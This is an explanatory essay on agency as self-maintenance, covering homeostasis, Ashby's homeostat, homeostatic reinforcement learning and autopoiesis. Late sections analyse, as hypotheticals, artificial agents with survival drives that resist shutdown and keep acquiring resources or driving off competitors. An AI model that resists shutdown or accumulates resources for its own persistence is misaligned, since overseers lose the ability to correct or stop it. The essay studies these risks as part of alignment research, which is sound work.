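# Self-maintenance as a defining feature of agents: homeostasis, fixed tolerances and whether artificial systems must preserve any invariant

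## Agents, homeostasis and the argument that links them

An agent is something that acts in its surroundings for the sake of some end. Biologists, philosophers and engineers apply the word to people, animals, bacteria, robots and computer programs, but they disagree about what separates an agent from a thing that merely moves. On one family of accounts, an agent is a system that keeps itself in existence, and it has goals because it can fail to do so. This idea grew out of the study of living things, and most of its vocabulary comes from physiology and control engineering.

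### Systems, states and feedback

A system is any part of the world chosen for study, and its environment is everything outside it that interacts with it. A system's state is the values of its variables at one moment. For a heated room, these could be the temperature and whether the heater is on. Feedback occurs when the result of a process affects how the process continues. In negative feedback, the effect opposes the change. A device detects that a quantity has moved away from a target value, called the set point, and acts to bring it back.

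Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, trace the principle to Ktesibios, who built a water clock in Alexandria in the second century BCE. When the water fell below the target level, a float dropped and opened a valve; when the water reached that level, the float closed the valve again. A household thermostat works in much the same way. Physiologists later described the body in these terms, and in 1965 one of them, Hammel, wrote the control of body temperature as a formula:

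R − R₀ = α(T − T_set)

R is the body's metabolic rate, R₀ its basal rate, T the measured temperature and T_set the set point. For heat production the constant α is negative, so a body colder than its set point burns more fuel. The extra heat raises T toward T_set, and R falls back toward R₀.

### Homeostasis, tolerances and invariants

Homeostasis means keeping an internal quantity within a range despite disturbances. The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word in 1926. According to *Robust Concentration and Frequency Control in Oscillatory Homeostats*, he chose the prefix "homeo" (similar) over "homo" (same) to allow for variation within limits. Textbooks tend to obscure this point, and Kuang and Naik (2026) complain in *How should we teach homeostasis?* that students come away believing that body temperature is fixed at 37 °C, when it keeps fluctuating and only the pattern of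 fluctuation is steady.

The set point also changes. Human body temperature peaks in the late afternoon and is lowest in the early morning. Fever is a larger shift, in which the body still regulates its temperature normally but towards a higher target. Mohiyeddini and Kamel-ElSayed (2026) describe the steps in *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction*. Immune cells respond to an infection by releasing signalling proteins. These act on the hypothalamus, the part of the brain that regulates temperature, and raise its set point from 37 °C to, say, 39 °C. A patient at 37 °C now feels cold, shivers and reaches for a blanket, while the vessels in the skin narrow to save heat. These responses stop when the patient's temperature reaches 39 °C.

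Some physiologists doubt that the body contains set points. A thermostat has a part that represents its target temperature. Romanovsky, whose work Bechtel and Bich discuss, argues that the brain region Hammel had in mind does not compare the current temperature with any stored value. He prefers to speak of a balance point, at which several independent loops settle. If he is right, a quantity can stay roughly constant although nothing in the organism represents the value it stays at.

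A tolerance is the range within which a quantity can vary before the system breaks down or dies. It is wider than the range a body defends at a given moment. For example, Burggren and Wang (2026) report in *Beyond canonical homeostasis* that during long voluntary dives, the pressure of carbon dioxide in captive dolphins' blood rises from 54 to 84 mmHg and their blood pH falls from 7.54 to 7.35, without harming them. An invariant is more general than either range. It is whatever stays the same about a system as long as it counts as that system, whether a value, a range, a pattern or an organisation.

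### Why tie agency to survival?

In 1943 Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, whose work helped to found cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), proposed that purposeful behaviour is behaviour under negative feedback, which means that a thermostat has a purpose. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected that this leaves out the larger system in which the feedback device operates, which is where the goals come from. A thermostat holds a room at 20 °C because its owner wants that temperature. If the heater breaks, the owner gets cold but the thermostat is unharmed, whereas a bacterium that fails to find food dies, regardless of what anyone wants it to do.

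Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), build a definition on this contrast. They reject looser ones, such as the textbook formula that an agent is anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, because these take for granted the notions that need explaining. An agent, in their view, meets three conditions:

- It marks itself off from its environment, without an observer to draw the line.
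- It is an active source of what passes between it and the environment.
- It regulates that exchange by a norm of its own, a standard it can meet or miss.

Their examples illustrate the three conditions. A person with Parkinson's disease produces the tremors in their own hands, but the tremors are not actions because no norm governs them. A kitten warmed by its mother is subject to a norm, since its temperature must stay within survivable bounds, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards food in a way that depends on its metabolism meets all three conditions.

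The norm comes from what Barandiaran and colleagues call precariousness. A cell's parts would decay if the cell's own activity stopped, so the cell has to act to go on existing. Planets, by contrast, cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. The condition about boundaries rests on a regress argument. If a system needs an observer to mark it off as one thing, that observer needs another, and so on without end, unless some systems mark themselves off. Jonas had said that people give an artefact its identity, whereas a living thing's identity is "owned by, not loaned to" it.

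### The survival argument

Reduced to four premises, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. An agent acts for goals of its own.
2. A goal is a system's own only if success or failure makes a difference to the system itself.
3. Success or failure makes a difference to a system only if its continued existence depends on what it does.
4. To continue to exist is to keep something invariant.

So every agent keeps something about itself invariant by its own activity. We will call this the survival argument. It gives only a necessary condition, because a system might keep itself going and still not be an agent.

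Premise 3 is the most open to challenge. A student who fails an exam is no nearer to death, yet the failure surely matters to the student. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that what is at stake need not be biological life, since habits, patterns of brain activity and social roles can also sustain themselves and can also lapse. Their formal definition requires only that an agent's adjustments help to maintain *some* of the processes that make it up. This answers the exam example, but it also makes the premise much easier to satisfy, because "continued existence" may now refer to one part of a system rather than the whole.

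The word "depends" is also ambiguous. Suppose the owner of a chess program will delete it if it loses a game. The program's existence then depends on what it does, but the owner maintains it. The conclusion is about a system's *own* activity, so it follows only if premise 3 means that the system itself secures, or helps secure, the conditions of its existence.

### Are organisms really agents?

Premise 1 is disputed even for living things. In the Quanta Magazine essay *Is Life Just Different?* (July 2026), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes the claim that organisms are agents from the claim that they merely behave as if they were. He thinks talk of agency is very often a fancy name for plasticity, an organism's ability to respond differently in different circumstances, which biologists have always recognised.

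James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, goes further. He regards agency as a psychological concept that belongs in descriptions of people's beliefs and intentions. In his view, a simple organism's apparent goal is just the contribution to fitness that natural selection has shaped its behaviour to make. In *Biological agency* (2025), DiFrisco and Gawne find no empirical support for the stronger claim that selection and physiology cannot explain agency. They also suspect that explaining behaviour by goals is circular, since a goal does not explain a behaviour if that behaviour is the only evidence for the goal.

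The biologist Sonia Sultan answers that attributing agency doesn't require assuming conscious desire. Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh define agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence by regulating its structures and activities, so their definition already includes self-maintenance. Ball responds to the charge of circularity in *A response to 'Biological agency'*. A fox's goal is to catch the hare even when the hare escapes, and researchers can look for the brain circuits that govern the chase. Natural selection explains why there are foxes that chase hares, but not when a particular fox will turn or give up.

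Ball makes a good case that goal-directed behaviour is real and has mechanisms that biologists can study. This does not establish premise 1, which requires the goals to be the system's own. Ball accepts that tiny robots programmed to chase one another would also be goal-directed, but their goals would be their programmer's.

The two sides disagree most clearly about a hypothetical bacterium that chemists assemble from scratch. On DiFrisco's account, it is hard to see how it could have goals, because it would have no evolutionary history. On Barandiaran and colleagues' account, it would have goals as soon as its metabolism began to run, because it could already fail to keep itself going. The survival argument needs something like the second view. If organisms without minds are agents only in the as-if sense, the argument could still be sound, but it would lose its clearest example, the bacterium.

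### Four readings of premise 4

That continuing to exist means keeping something invariant sounds like a truism. Whether it is one depends on what "something" covers.

An invariant could be a quantity that always stays at one value. Body temperature is not invariant in this sense, because it changes with fever and over the day, and few other quantities in an organism look more promising.

A system has a fixed range if some quantity x stays between the same two limits, a ≤ x(t) ≤ b, at every time t while the system exists. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called quantities that must stay within limits essential variables. A moving set point is compatible with a fixed range, since humans can tolerate body temperatures of both 37 °C and 39 °C. An objection would have to show that the limits themselves move.

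In the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, the invariant is the system's organisation, meaning the way its parts produce and depend on one another. This organisation stays the same, though quantities may drift and parts may come and go.

In *unbroken continuation*, each state of the system develops from the previous one. Nothing in particular has to last from beginning to end, just as a rope holds together although no fibre runs its whole length.

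A fixed value, range or organisation stays the same at every moment, whereas mere continuation requires only that something carries over from each moment to the next, and it can be a different thing each time. Development is harder to classify because an embryo's state is always changing while its course of change stays constant. The embryologist C. H. Waddington used the word homeorhesis for the tendency of a developing system to return to its usual course of change after a disturbance.

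How much the survival argument proves depends on what premise 4 means. If it means a fixed range, an investigator can use the conclusion to decide what to look for in a suspected agent, and a single counterexample would refute it. If it means continuation, the premise is hard to dispute but the conclusion has very little content, because a stone continues too. The only informative part is then the phrase "by its own activity". An invariant is informative only if one can describe it without first naming the system it belongs to, so it does not help to reply that anything that persists keeps the property of being itself.

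### Six test cases

Six systems, from the plainly inert to the disputed, put pressure on different premises.

| System | What stays steady or returns | What keeps it so | What failure costs the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Its resting position | Gravity and friction | Nothing |
| Thermostat | The temperature of the room | The heater it switches, at a target its owner chose | Nothing |
| Hurricane | A rotating pattern of wind and cloud | Its own circulation, which draws heat from warm sea | It breaks up |
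| Bacterium | A working metabolism inside a membrane | Its own chemistry and movement | It dies |
| Chess program | Its code | The computer and the people who run it | Nothing, unless someone deletes it |
| Language-model agent | The model's trained parameters and its stored instructions | The servers and the people who run them | Nothing, unless someone shuts it down |

Stability alone is not enough for self-maintenance. A pendulum returns to rest after a push, but its existence does not depend on doing so. A hurricane's winds help draw up the heat that drives them, so its existence depends on what it does, yet hardly anyone calls it an agent. Quanta Magazine's essay says that living things have goals, while hurricanes "just are". One way to exclude hurricanes is to use Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, which also requires an agent to adjust its exchange with the environment in ways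 that help it last. A hurricane does not seem to do this when it drifts over land and loses its supply of heat.

The chess program poses the opposite problem. It picks moves because they tend to bring about a win, and it changes its plan when the opponent blocks it, which is much of what people ordinarily mean by pursuing a goal. Yet losing a game does not change the program. Either winning is not the program's own goal, as premises 2 and 3 together imply, or one of those premises is false. The choice is starker for a language-model agent, a language model run in a loop with tools and memory to carry out tasks. It can work through a task of many steps and recover from its own mistakes, but its operators can pause it, copy it or restore it from a saved state whatever the outcome.

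## Staying within limits: Ashby's essential variables and learning machines built on them

The fixed-range reading of premise 4 comes from Ashby, a British psychiatrist who wanted to explain learning. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he asked how a brain that obeys ordinary physics can learn to produce behaviour that benefits the animal. His recurring example was a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may sniff at the flames, stalk them or walk into them, whereas an experienced cat sits just close enough to keep warm. Ashby wanted to know what kind of machine could make that change without a designer to adjust it.

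### Essential variables and survival

Ashby first needed a definition of survival that an experimenter could apply to measurements. Matter and energy remain after death, so basic physics does not distinguish a live horse from a dead one, yet the two "fetch quite different prices in the market". He proposed that an animal survives as long as certain variables, which depend on its species, stay within physiological limits. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 to 30 mmHg soon kills him. These essential variables also depend on one another. If a rat's pulse stops, its breathing soon stops too, its body falls to room temperature, and bacteria multiply in its tissues.

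An experimenter finds the essential variables of a species by displacing different variables in its members and observing the results. The animal recovers from some large displacements, but after others the deviations grow until it has turned into something very different. On this account, an animal survives as long as every essential variable stays within its fixed range. The viability region is the set of states in which all of them do.

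Behaviour is adaptive, in Ashby's sense, if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. Blood glucose is a simple example. Below about 0.06 per cent the tissues starve, and above about 0.18 per cent there are other harms. When the level drops towards the lower limit, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, the liver turns its stores into glucose, and the animal gets hungry. When it climbs too high, insulin makes the liver take up glucose, and the kidneys excrete some of the excess. Similarly, a cat that backs away from a fierce fire keeps its skin temperature within limits by moving its whole body. Ashby extended the definition to houses and cars, since a roof keeps the skin dry and springs reduce the stress on the bones.

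Ashby called a system stable with respect to a region if no path that starts in the region leaves it. If the region is the viability region, adaptive behaviour is the behaviour of a stable system. Because the environment keeps disturbing the essential variables, an animal has to be stable in this sense to survive.

The definition is testable, unlike most versions of premise 4, but it rests on two assumptions. Ashby assumed that the limits are settled once the experimenter has named the species, so an animal whose essential variables change during its life would be a problem for him. His procedure for finding the variables also relies on someone judging when the animal has become "something very different", which is already a judgement about identity.

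Ashby also saw a difficulty in judging adaptation by survival. When a Roman soldier killed Archimedes at Syracuse, he wrote, it is not easy to say whether the soldier's behaviour was better adapted. He claimed only that survival is the right measure for primitive organisms, leaving aside whatever they do to reproduce. So his theory covers goals that serve survival but gives no reason to think that all goals do.

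### The homeostat

Ashby built the homeostat to show that a machine could reach stability on its own. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top.

1. Each unit sends out a current proportional to the angle between its magnet and the central position.
2. The current flows through coils in the other three units and turns their magnets, so every magnet affects every other.
3. On the way to each coil, one component sets the direction of the current and another sets its strength. Together these settings decide whether a small push to a magnet dies away or grows.
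4. If a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and a switch in that unit steps to the next of its 25 positions. Each position holds different settings, which Ashby took from a table of random numbers.
5. If the magnet is still too far out two or three seconds later, the switch steps again. The stepping ends once all the magnets stay within the limit.

In modern notation, x is the vector of the four angles. Between steps of the switches, the angles change roughly as dx/dt = Ax, where the matrix A holds the strengths and directions of the connections. When unit i passes its limit, the machine replaces settings in row i of A with new random numbers. It keeps drawing new numbers until it gets a matrix that keeps the magnets within their limits. The magnets return to the centre after any small push if all the eigenvalues of A have negative real parts.

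Ashby called this property ultrastability. An ordinary stable system has one way of responding to disturbances. An ultrastable system switches to another whenever its current one carries a variable past a limit, and keeps the first that doesn't. For example, if a mechanic connects an autopilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it will respond to a small roll by increasing the roll until the plane crashes. A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll, but only until the roll became large enough to trigger new settings.

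The homeostat behaved as Ashby predicted. In one test he reversed a connection by hand, the magnet moved to its limit, and the first new setting brought it back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. In another test he joined two magnets with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat found settings that were stable with the fibre in place, but the system became unstable when he removed it.

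In an animal, the limit that triggers a change of behaviour must lie inside the lethal limit, or the change comes too late. Pain normally provides such a trigger. Ashby cites a seven-year-old girl who was healthy but could not feel pain. She had broken and dislocated an arm at age one without complaint, and her mother several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against a hot stove.

Crossing one of the homeostat's limits triggers a change in the machine but doesn't damage it. The homeostat keeps quantities within a fixed range by its own activity, as the survival argument says every agent must, although it comes to no harm if it fails. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) argue in *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour* that a system's goals remain its designer's, however flexibly it behaves, as long as the designer specifies what the system is and the system cannot regenerate its own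 constitution. On that view, the goal of keeping the magnets within 45° is Ashby's rather than the homeostat's. The survival argument states only a necessary condition, so the homeostat isn't a counterexample, but it shows how easily a system can meet that condition.

### Why random search does not scale

Ashby acknowledged several of the machine's failings. It cannot make use of partial success, since a setting either holds or it doesn't. It also has no memory, so if it adapts to one environment, then to another, and then returns to the first, it usually has to start again. And it cannot cope with sudden dangers, because it changes only after a variable has drifted towards a limit. He thought that animals, as hunters and trappers know, are not much better at this.

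The worst problem is how long the search can take. Suppose a random setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and the machine takes one second on average to find a stable one. If a single setting has to work in N environments, and the chances are independent, the probability falls to 1/10ᴺ and the average search time grows to 10ᴺ⁻¹ seconds. That is 100 seconds for three environments and more than three billion centuries for twenty.

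Adding units similarly makes it harder for a homeostat to settle, because each new variable is another that can leave its limits. Ashby judged that a fully connected homeostat on the scale of a brain would have practically no chance of settling. In *Ashby’s mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated a robot controlled by a homeostat and also found that adding units lengthened the search for stability.

Ashby's solution was to give up full connection between the variables. If many variables stay constant much of the time, the system divides into parts that can adapt more or less separately. This makes adaptation much faster. A machine that could solve the twenty problems one at a time, keeping each solution while it worked on the next, would need about twenty seconds at the same odds.

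### Is stability too common to matter?

Ashby said that stability, in this account, is not special to living things. He wrote that a medieval scientist who saw a pendulum return to rest would have said that it "seeks the centre", and he was happy to call this goal-seeking. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* quotes his later, broader claim that systems in general go to equilibrium, and that every machine performs a selection by leaving some states and staying in others.

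Cosma Shalizi points out in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* that some chaotic systems wander over nearly all their possible states and never settle, so the claim that every system becomes stable is too strong. Stability is still common enough that finding it in a system is only weak evidence that the system is an agent.

Stefano Franchi interpreted the homeostat more radically, as a picture of life as passive. The machine rests until something disturbs it, acts only to return to rest, and so takes its direction from outside. Egbert disagrees in *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive*, arguing that living systems have to work to keep their essential variables within limits. He adds that Ashby built the homeostat to study adaptivity, which is related to autonomy but distinct from it, so Ashby's results neither support nor undermine the idea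 that organisms set their own norms. Another commentary, *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive*, accepts Franchi's reading of the machine but denies that it fits living beings. Franchi replied in his *Author's Response* that he was proposing a theoretical exploration, not a thesis about what life is.

Ashby's text supports Egbert's first point. Ashby wrote that "even the drift of time" displaces the essential variables, and that a muscle holding a steady tension metabolises continuously, so the organism is active even when the variable is constant. A pendulum at the bottom of its swing needs no energy to stay there, whereas a bacterium that stops working drifts out of its viability region and dies. This need for energy distinguishes the bacterium from the pendulum, but not from the hurricane, which also runs on a supply of energy.

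### Learning to stay within limits

Modern versions replace the random search with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that bring more of a numerical reward. Yoshida (2018), in *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, kept Ashby's essential variables but changed the objective. His agent maximises the probability of surviving over many steps. If sₖ is the chance of getting through step k, given survival so far, the chance of getting through T steps is

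P(alive after T steps) = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T

An action that looks safe now can lower the later terms, for instance by leading the agent away from food. The homeostat does not account for this because it responds only after a limit has been passed. Yoshida derived a reward from the survival objective and tested it in simulation, including in environments the agent had to perceive visually. The agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their essential variables stable without a separate reward for any of these.

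A closely related method, homeostatic reinforcement learning, rewards the agent for moving closer to a set point. Let hᵢ be the level of an internal quantity such as energy or water, and hᵢ* its set point. A common measure of the distance, called the drive, is

D(h) = √Σᵢ(hᵢ* − hᵢ)²

and the reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls:

rₜ = D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁)

For an agent with one need and a set point of 5, going from 3 to 4 earns a reward of 1, while going from 5 to 6 earns −1, so food is rewarding when the agent is hungry and unpleasant when it is full.

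This looks like a goal that the agent can satisfy and be done with. But a reinforcement learner usually maximises the sum of its future rewards, with each later step counting for less by a factor γ between 0 and 1. When one adds up the rewards above, most of the terms combine, and the total comes to

D(h₀) − (1 − γ)(D(h₁) + γD(h₂) + γ²D(h₃) + …)

The agent cannot change D(h₀), its initial drive. It gets the most reward by keeping its drive low at every later time, so a capable planner that is full today still has a reason to prepare for tomorrow.

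The set points also move the method away from Ashby, who needed only limits. *Situating homeostasis in organisms* (2024) makes a similar complaint about cybernetics in general, arguing that cyberneticists took Bernard and Cannon's question of how organisms maintain the conditions their tissues need and narrowed it to feedback that holds single variables at set points. A set point also need not relate to survival. A programmer can give an agent a set point for the number of files in a folder, and the agent will defend it just as it would defend a set point for its energy.

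### A proposal for mortal machines

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that artificial agents will cope with unfamiliar situations, and care about others, only if they face the conditions that living bodies face. They take two of these conditions from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. The first is that the agent is part of its environment, so that events can damage its sensors, its limbs or the process that chooses its actions. The second is that, unless the agent acts to prevent it, it drifts towards states from which it cannot recover.

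Reinforcement learning already has "terminal" states, but reaching one usually just ends a round and restarts the simulation. Christov-Moore and colleagues mean states that no reset will undo. To simulate an agent that faces such states, they suggest sensors that get noisier with wear, motors that weaken as energy runs low, and random damage to memory.

To stay out of terminal states for long, they argue, an agent should seek empowerment, which measures how much its actions can influence what happens later. The usual formula is

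E = max I(A; S′)

where I(A; S′) is the information, in bits, that the agent's choice of action A carries about the later state S′, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. An agent with four actions that reliably lead to four different places has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. For a dead agent every action leads to the same state, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. Avoiding death thus becomes a special case of keeping one's options open.

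The step from there to care is less secure. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that others can widen or narrow an agent's options, that cooperation usually widens them, and that an agent may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself. They report no simulation of their own and rely on earlier experiments. In one line of work, agents that tried to keep as many future paths open as possible went straight for food when their energy was low and roamed freely when it wasn't. One such agent gave up some of its own freedom of action to let a "pet" move about more, but only when the pet's states were among those the agent tracked.

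The most relevant experiment paired two agents that both had to maintain homeostasis to survive. An agent that could only observe its partner's condition did not help. It helped only when its own drive included the partner's deviations from homeostasis. Christov-Moore and colleagues take this as support for their idea of an expanding self. I think it counts at least partly against that idea, because vulnerability alone did not produce care and the researchers had to build in the concern for the partner.

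They also acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist being shut down. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be even more dangerous, though this is conjecture.

### A worked example: foraging

In a small model of how the need to survive affects an agent's appetite, the agent dies when its energy reaches 0. It must forage at every step, and each step adds one unit of energy with probability 0.6 or removes one with probability 0.4.

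Suppose first that it can store as much as it likes. Let q be the chance that its energy ever falls one unit below its present level. It loses a unit straight away with probability 0.4. Otherwise it gains one, and must then fall by two, which has probability q². So

q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the right one is 2/3 because the agent gains energy on average. To die from energy n, it has to fall by one unit n times, so its chance of ever dying is (2/3)ⁿ. That is 44% from 2 units, 13% from 5 and under 2% from 10, so an agent that gains energy in its early steps may live for ever.

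Now suppose the agent can hold at most C units and wastes anything it gains beyond that. It is then certain to die eventually, because C losses in a row would kill it from any level, and over unlimited time such a run is bound to occur. A larger store delays death on average. Starting from a full store, the average number of steps until death is 15(1.5ᶜ − 1) − 5C.

| Most energy the agent can store | Average steps until death, from a full store |
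|---|---|
| 5 | 74 |
| 10 | 800 |
| 20 | About 50,000 |
| 30 | About 2.9 million |

Each extra unit of capacity lengthens the agent's life by about half or more. An agent that held its energy at or below 5 would stay comfortably within its limits but die after 74 steps on average.

### Do bounded goals stay bounded?

Some AI safety researchers hope that homeostatic goals would make powerful systems less dangerous. The worry they address is about maximisers. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible always has a use for more resources. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas proposes to give agents several goals, each with a target, and to penalise deviations in both directions. In symbols, an agent with levels xᵢ, targets xᵢ* and weights wᵢ would maximise

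−Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

Squaring each target's error discourages an agent from neglecting one goal for the sake of another. With equal weights, missing one target by 4 gives a penalty of 16, while missing two targets by 2 each gives a total penalty of only 8. An agent told to make 100 paperclips would make about 100 and then stop. Pihlakas also expects such an agent to accept correction more readily, because it has little left to gain once its targets are met and because its designers would build it to expect the targets to change. The practical evidence is thin. Pihlakas reports 15 years of use in workforce-planning software, which is very different from an agent acting in the open world.

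Sceptics of this proposal argue that if the agent also tries to reduce its chance of being out of balance in the future, it is really a maximiser, and if it doesn't, it will not be much good at long-range tasks.

The foraging model supports the first half of the dilemma for some agents. Suppose a forager has a set point of 5 for the energy in its body and can also keep a larder. The set point stops it from overeating but doesn't limit the larder, and a larder of 5 units raises its life expectancy from 74 steps to 800. If its goal is to live as long as possible, it will always want a bigger larder. Pihlakas concedes more generally that money and protection against future risks can remain unbounded as means, even when the final goals are bounded. The suggested remedy is diminishing returns, but whether returns diminish depends on what the agent measures. If it measures its risk of ever dying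 and storage is unlimited, each extra unit removes a third of the remaining risk, so the benefit soon becomes tiny and even a small penalty for gathering will make the agent stop. But if it measures expected lifetime under a cap, each extra unit is worth more than the last.

But planning ahead doesn't by itself make an agent insatiable. A forager that looks only ten steps ahead is perfectly safe with 11 units, so a twelfth adds nothing. One that looks ahead forever but tolerates a 1% risk of dying can stop at 12 units if its storage is unlimited. If its storage is capped, it cannot meet that standard, because it is certain to die eventually, but with room for about 22 units it can keep the risk over the next 1,000 steps below 1%. The dilemma leaves out agents like these, which plan ahead but stop accumulating, because it equates reducing a risk with minimising it.

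They stop only because food is easy enough to find, though. If the chance of finding it fell from 0.6 to 0.5, the forager would be certain to die eventually from any starting level, even with unlimited storage. It could then bring its lifetime risk down to 1% only by improving its chance of finding food, for example by fencing off the food or driving away competitors. A tolerance for risk limits what an agent acquires only if the agent can reduce its risk to that level. Competition may also favour agents with lower tolerances, since those that take more care to survive are the ones that remain.

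So the form of the goal matters less than what the agent does about the future. Under Yoshida's objective, the probability of survival, the agent never has enough unless its horizon is short or it is completely safe. Empowerment is even more open-ended, because more options always count as an improvement. In Christov-Moore and colleagues' design, the homeostatic part sets limits and the empowerment part gives the agent a reason to look beyond them.

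The case for bounded goals is strongest for agents that do not need to survive. Once the paperclip maker has its 100 paperclips, switching it off does not interfere with its goal. But if an agent's goal is to regulate its own energy, switching it off causes the largest possible deviation from the level it tries to maintain.

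## Self-production: systems that make and keep up their own parts

Ashby's homeostat changed its own settings, but Ashby built its magnets and coils and had to replace any that broke. A living cell makes its own parts. It turns food into enzymes and membrane, which carry out the chemistry that makes more of both. Some theorists start their accounts of agency from this self-production. For them, the invariant in premise 4 is the way a system's parts produce one another, even if its temperature or blood pressure changes.

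### Autopoiesis

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela asked what all living things have in common, and answered with the theory of autopoiesis. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) they distinguish a machine's organisation from its structure. The organisation is the relations that make it a machine of its kind. The structure is the actual parts of a particular machine and the relations between them. A brass clock and a plastic clock can share an organisation although their structures differ.

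An autopoietic machine is a network of processes that produce parts. The parts interact to keep regenerating the network, and they give it a boundary that makes it a distinct thing in space. In a cell, metabolism makes the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds the metabolism together. A car also runs on linked processes, but they don't make its pistons or tyres. A cell's organisation consists of processes, so it is lost when they stop, whereas a crystal's consists of the positions of its parts, which can stay the same without any activity.

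Maturana and Varela class autopoietic machines as homeostatic machines that hold an unusual variable constant, their own organisation. Such a machine can change in size, temperature and composition, and can replace every molecule it contains, as long as its parts keep producing one another. It disintegrates if a disturbance exceeds what the network can compensate for.

This invariant has some content, since one can describe it without naming any particular system, and stones and cars lack it. But the description is the same for every living thing, so we can use it to tell that a bacterium is still alive, but not that it is still the same bacterium. When a bacterium divides, two cells have the organisation that one had before, and the theory gives us no way to decide whether the original has survived. The claim that an autopoietic machine keeps its organisation is also much harder to test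 than Ashby's claim, since an experimenter could find that he had put the lower limit for blood pressure in the wrong place. A machine that lost its organisation would not be a counterexample, because it would no longer be autopoietic. Maturana and Varela themselves present the constancy of organisation as a consequence of the definition.

They also don't support premise 1. In their view, purposes and functions belong to an observer's description of a machine, not to the machine itself. An engineer mentions a device's purpose to help a listener picture how it works. Autopoiesis therefore gives an organism something to keep constant but no goals, and the theorists who wanted to derive goals from it had to add something.

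### Better and worse

Suppose one bacterium sits in a drop of sugar solution and another sits in plain water with enough reserves to last an hour. Both are producing their own parts, so both are equally autopoietic. Maturana and Varela's definition gives a biologist no grounds for saying that the second is in trouble before it dies, or that a bacterium swimming towards a poison is making a mistake while its network is still intact.

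In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo, later one of the three authors of *Defining Agency*, proposed adaptivity to fill this gap. A system is adaptive if, when it comes close enough to the edge of its viability region, it does two things:

- It responds differently to changes that take it towards the edge and changes that take it away.
- Its response slows or reverses the changes that take it towards the edge, so that it doesn't cross.

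Let d be a system's distance from the edge of viability. Autopoiesis alone distinguishes only d > 0 from d = 0, but an adaptive system is also sensitive to whether d is rising or falling. It can therefore do better or worse by degrees. A bacterium in plain water is doing worse than one in sugar because its d is falling, and swimming in search of food is the right response because it can make d rise again.

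Adaptivity takes time. In a passage that Barandiaran and colleagues quote, Di Paolo divides an action into phases: the system senses a bad tendency, a mechanism starts up, the tendency reverses, and the mechanism switches off. All of this has to happen after the disturbance but before the system can no longer recover, so a system that any disturbance would kill at once could not be adaptive. The homeostat has a simple version of this, but it reacts only once a magnet has passed its limit and does not track which way the magnet is heading.

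Autopoiesis doesn't guarantee adaptivity. A very simple cell might keep making its parts only because its surroundings never changed much. It would be alive by Maturana and Varela's definition, even though it would do nothing to improve its chances of survival.

### Closure of constraints

Autopoiesis also left the idea of a self-producing network rather vague. A cell takes in food and gives off waste and heat, so it is open to its surroundings, yet theorists describe its organisation as closed. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, complain that nobody had said exactly what is closed, or how a cell differs from the many nonliving cycles in nature, such as the water cycle.

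They answer by separating processes from constraints. A process is any change in which something, A, becomes something else, B. A constraint C on that process meets two conditions at a given time scale:

1. The process goes differently under the influence of C.
2. The features of C that make this difference are the same at the end of the process as at the beginning.

For example, the enzyme lactase in a bacterium meets the first condition because it speeds up the splitting of lactose into two simpler sugars. It meets the second because, although it binds to the lactose and changes shape while it works, it then lets go and returns to its original form. The lactose, which is the material of the reaction, is used up.

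A lactase molecule splits lactose in a fraction of a second, but over longer periods it falls apart, and the cell has to make another. Ribosomes build lactase by linking amino acids in the order given by a strand of messenger RNA. This takes about a minute and uses up neither the ribosome nor the strand. Ribosomes and messenger RNA are therefore constraints on the production of lactase, as lactase is on the splitting of lactose. Montévil and Mossio say that one constraint depends on another when the second steers a process that makes or repairs the first.

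A set of constraints has closure if every member depends directly on another member, every member helps to produce or repair another member, and the set cannot be split into two sets that each meet these requirements. A much simplified cell is one example.

| Constraint | What it steers | What renews it |
|---|---|---|
| Enzymes that make lipids | The conversion of small molecules into lipids | Ribosomes |
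| Membrane | The movement of molecules in and out of the cell | Enzymes that make lipids |
| Ribosomes | The linking of amino acids into proteins | The membrane, which keeps the parts of new ribosomes close enough together to assemble |

A glass flask also affects the cell, since it holds the broth the cell lives in, but the flask is part of the environment because nothing in the cell maintains it. The water cycle has no closure because clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another without controlling one another's production. The sun and the ground control that production, and neither depends on the water.

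Montévil and Mossio argue that closure is an invariant in the sense that it is present in any stretch of an organism's life long enough to include its slower repairs. The particular constraints can change as the organism develops, gaining some functions and losing others, but those present at any given time sustain each other. The fourth premise is therefore compatible with more change than Ashby's fixed limits allow. But this invariant is so abstract that a tadpole shares it with every other organism, not just with the frog it becomes. The philosopher Kathryn Nave draws a more radical conclusion from metabolism, that there may be no fixed parameter for an organism to preserve.

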